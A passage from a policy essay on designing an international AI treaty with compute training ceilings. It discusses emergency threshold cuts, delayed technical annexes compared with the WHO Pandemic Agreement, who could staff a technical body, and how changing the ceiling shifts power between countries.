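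The objections about lock-in and withdrawal apply mainly to permanent cuts, while the danger of sudden progress mainly calls for fast temporary ones. A treaty could therefore make temporary cuts easy but require the same approval for permanent cuts as for permanent increases. For instance, one council member's support could extend an emergency cut by 90 days while experts repeated the tests. Keeping the lower ceiling after that would need both members' approval, as raising it would. A government might abuse this rule to hold back a rival, but it would have to stop its own large training runs as well.

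### Terms left to a later annex

Negotiators who cannot agree on a threshold may want to sign the general promises first and settle the technical terms in an annex, but this can delay the treaty itself, as with the WHO Pandemic Agreement. The World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, adopted the agreement in May 2025 but left to an annex the system for sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them. Governments cannot sign or ratify the agreement without the annex, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026).

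WHO member states missed their first target for finishing the PABS annex, the Assembly of May 2026. Further rounds in July and September also ended without consensus. After another round in November, they reaffirmed their aim of finishing in time for the Assembly of May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). If they succeed, states will be able to begin joining the agreement two years after its adoption at the earliest. If the computation needed for a given AI capability fell to a third of its level each year, it would fall to a ninth in those two years.

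Developing countries want assurances that they will receive vaccines made from the samples and genetic sequences they share. Developed countries have argued for anonymous access to the sequences, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. Anonymous access would make it hard to trace a company that owed something in return. The annex therefore contains much of the bargain, and developing countries would lose leverage if they joined the agreement before settling it.

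Governments also disagree about what the system should cover. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), an account from the advocacy group Third World Network, quotes a draft that defines a "pathogen with pandemic potential" as any pathogen that could spread continuously among people and cause a pandemic emergency. In September delegates were still discussing how to assess that risk, whether to add a list of examples and whether to exclude influenza viruses. They had not settled who would sit on the system's advisory group or to whom it would report. The negotiators of an AI treaty would face the same questions about which AI systems to cover and how to set up its technical body.

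Negotiators can deliberately leave terms until later. A framework convention, such as the 1992 UN climate convention, sets general duties and leaves specific ones to later protocols. The legal scholars José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas, whose work Scholefield and colleagues review, recommend listing the expected protocols at the start, with a timetable for negotiating them. The pandemic negotiators fell behind even though they had a defined annex and a target date.

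Scher and colleagues put their thresholds in the main text but leave several other terms to annexes, including a precise definition of an AI chip and the procedures for monitoring training. They also define the clusters the treaty covers by computing power, which partly protects it against delay because inspections need not stop while the parties argue over which processors count as AI chips. Other drafters could write a provisional figure into the treaty for each missing term, to apply until the parties agreed on a better one. A government that found the provisional figure too strict would then have a reason to finish the annex, though one that liked it might prefer to prolong the negotiations.

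### Who could staff the technical body?

Several international groups already study advanced AI, but none was set up to decide a treaty's limits. The UN's scientific panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. Its task is to assess existing research on AI's opportunities and risks and summarise it in an annual report. The panel has the wide international membership a treaty body would need, but it does not run a laboratory or inspect companies. Its mandate also covers only non-military AI, whereas a training ceiling would have to apply to armed forces too.

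The *International AI Safety Report*, commissioned by the British government and chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, focuses on the risks of advanced general-purpose systems. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the first edition appeared in January 2025 with contributions from 33 countries. A second followed in February 2026. The people who write it could help a treaty body explain what the evidence supports and where experts disagree. But a director-general could not use a yearly review of published research to decide whether to stop a particular training run that week.

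The national AI institutes come closest to having the right staff, because they test models themselves. Their international network, launched in November 2024, brought together Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China was not a member. Scholefield and colleagues report that China had no official national institute in early 2025, although researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that together did similar work. By then, the British and American institutes had jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These tests could reveal dangers, but the British institute said they could not certify a model as safe.

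In September 2026 the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI. The two countries are the two council members in the Scher draft, and the dialogue would be an obvious place for them to bargain over a threshold. Their diplomats would still need somebody to test models and calculate the figures.

A treaty body could combine these elements, with testers from the institutes, Chinese specialists and reviewers from a wider group of countries. It would have few people to recruit from. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the research their draft restricts. Many of them work for AI companies, so the body would need rules on conflicts of interest. The draft's ban would also leave some of them looking for other work, and the body could hire them. Governments did something similar after the Cold War, when the International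 Science and Technology Center gave Soviet nuclear researchers peaceful work.

The new staff's knowledge would gradually go out of date. If the treaty succeeded, they would mainly see training runs below 10^24 FLOP that used approved methods, so they might be slow to recognise a new technique from a secret laboratory.

They would also depend on companies for evidence. Inspectors can check much of what a developer must declare before a run, such as its code and data, but the developer knows its own model best. It may know which instructions produce the model's strongest performance, and it has little reason to disclose them. Scholefield and colleagues distinguish tests in which an auditor uses a model as a customer would from tests in which the auditor can examine or adjust its inner workings. The second kind can reveal more but gives outsiders access to valuable secrets.

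For that reason an institute may be able to carry out its most thorough tests only on models developed in its own country. Other countries would then have to accept its results. Britain and the United States might do so, but China would be unlikely to lower a ceiling because an American institute reported a danger in an American model and kept the evidence secret. The Scher draft would have the body test models at its own or other monitored facilities and give the American and Chinese governments everything it learns, without filtering or withholding anything. A French company would therefore have to trust both governments with whatever its application revealed about its methods. The company might accept this if the alternative was no permission to train, but French officials would have good reason to ask for a seat on the council.

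Under the draft, the council members pay for the body's regular budget and must agree on the amount. Either member could also weaken the body by refusing to approve funds for more testers, even if it never used its veto over a threshold.

### How a new number changes the balance of power

Even competent and impartial staff would make decisions that favour some countries over others. At full speed, 10,000 H100 chips can perform 10^24 FLOP in about 28 hours, which means many governments could afford to train a model up to that ceiling. A country with a million chips could train more such models, but not larger ones. At a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, the 10,000 chips would need more than three years for one run, while a cluster of 200,000 could finish in about two months. Raising the ceiling would therefore help the country with the most chips, and lowering it would reduce the value of its lead.

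A lower ceiling could also protect a country's lead in existing models. The draft lets governments and companies keep using models they trained before the treaty, including those that took more than 10^24 FLOP. Suppose the United States had the strongest of these and its armed forces used them to find weaknesses in computer networks. Lowering the ceiling for new models would make it harder for China to train a rival. China might then press for a lower limit on modifying old models, which would prevent the United States from adapting its own to new military tasks. Each government could present its position as a safety measure.

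The method of counting compute can have similar effects. A majority of governments could write rules that slow down a type of chip used mainly by one country, and Aarne and Petrie expect major powers to insist on a veto partly to prevent this. If the technical body changed the Scher draft's definition of FLOP to count only the 16-bit equivalent, developers whose chips worked mostly with shorter numbers could do more training under the same ceiling. Such a change could put a company months ahead of its competitors, and few ministers would read the technical note that introduced it.

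An emergency cut would also reveal information. If the ceiling fell overnight from 10^24 to 3 × 10^23 FLOP, other governments could infer that someone had found a danger in a model of roughly that size. A government with hidden chips would have a better idea of how much computation it needed. The director-general could conceal the evidence by cutting the ceiling further than necessary, but that would stop more harmless work and make the figure harder to justify to the governments that had to approve it.
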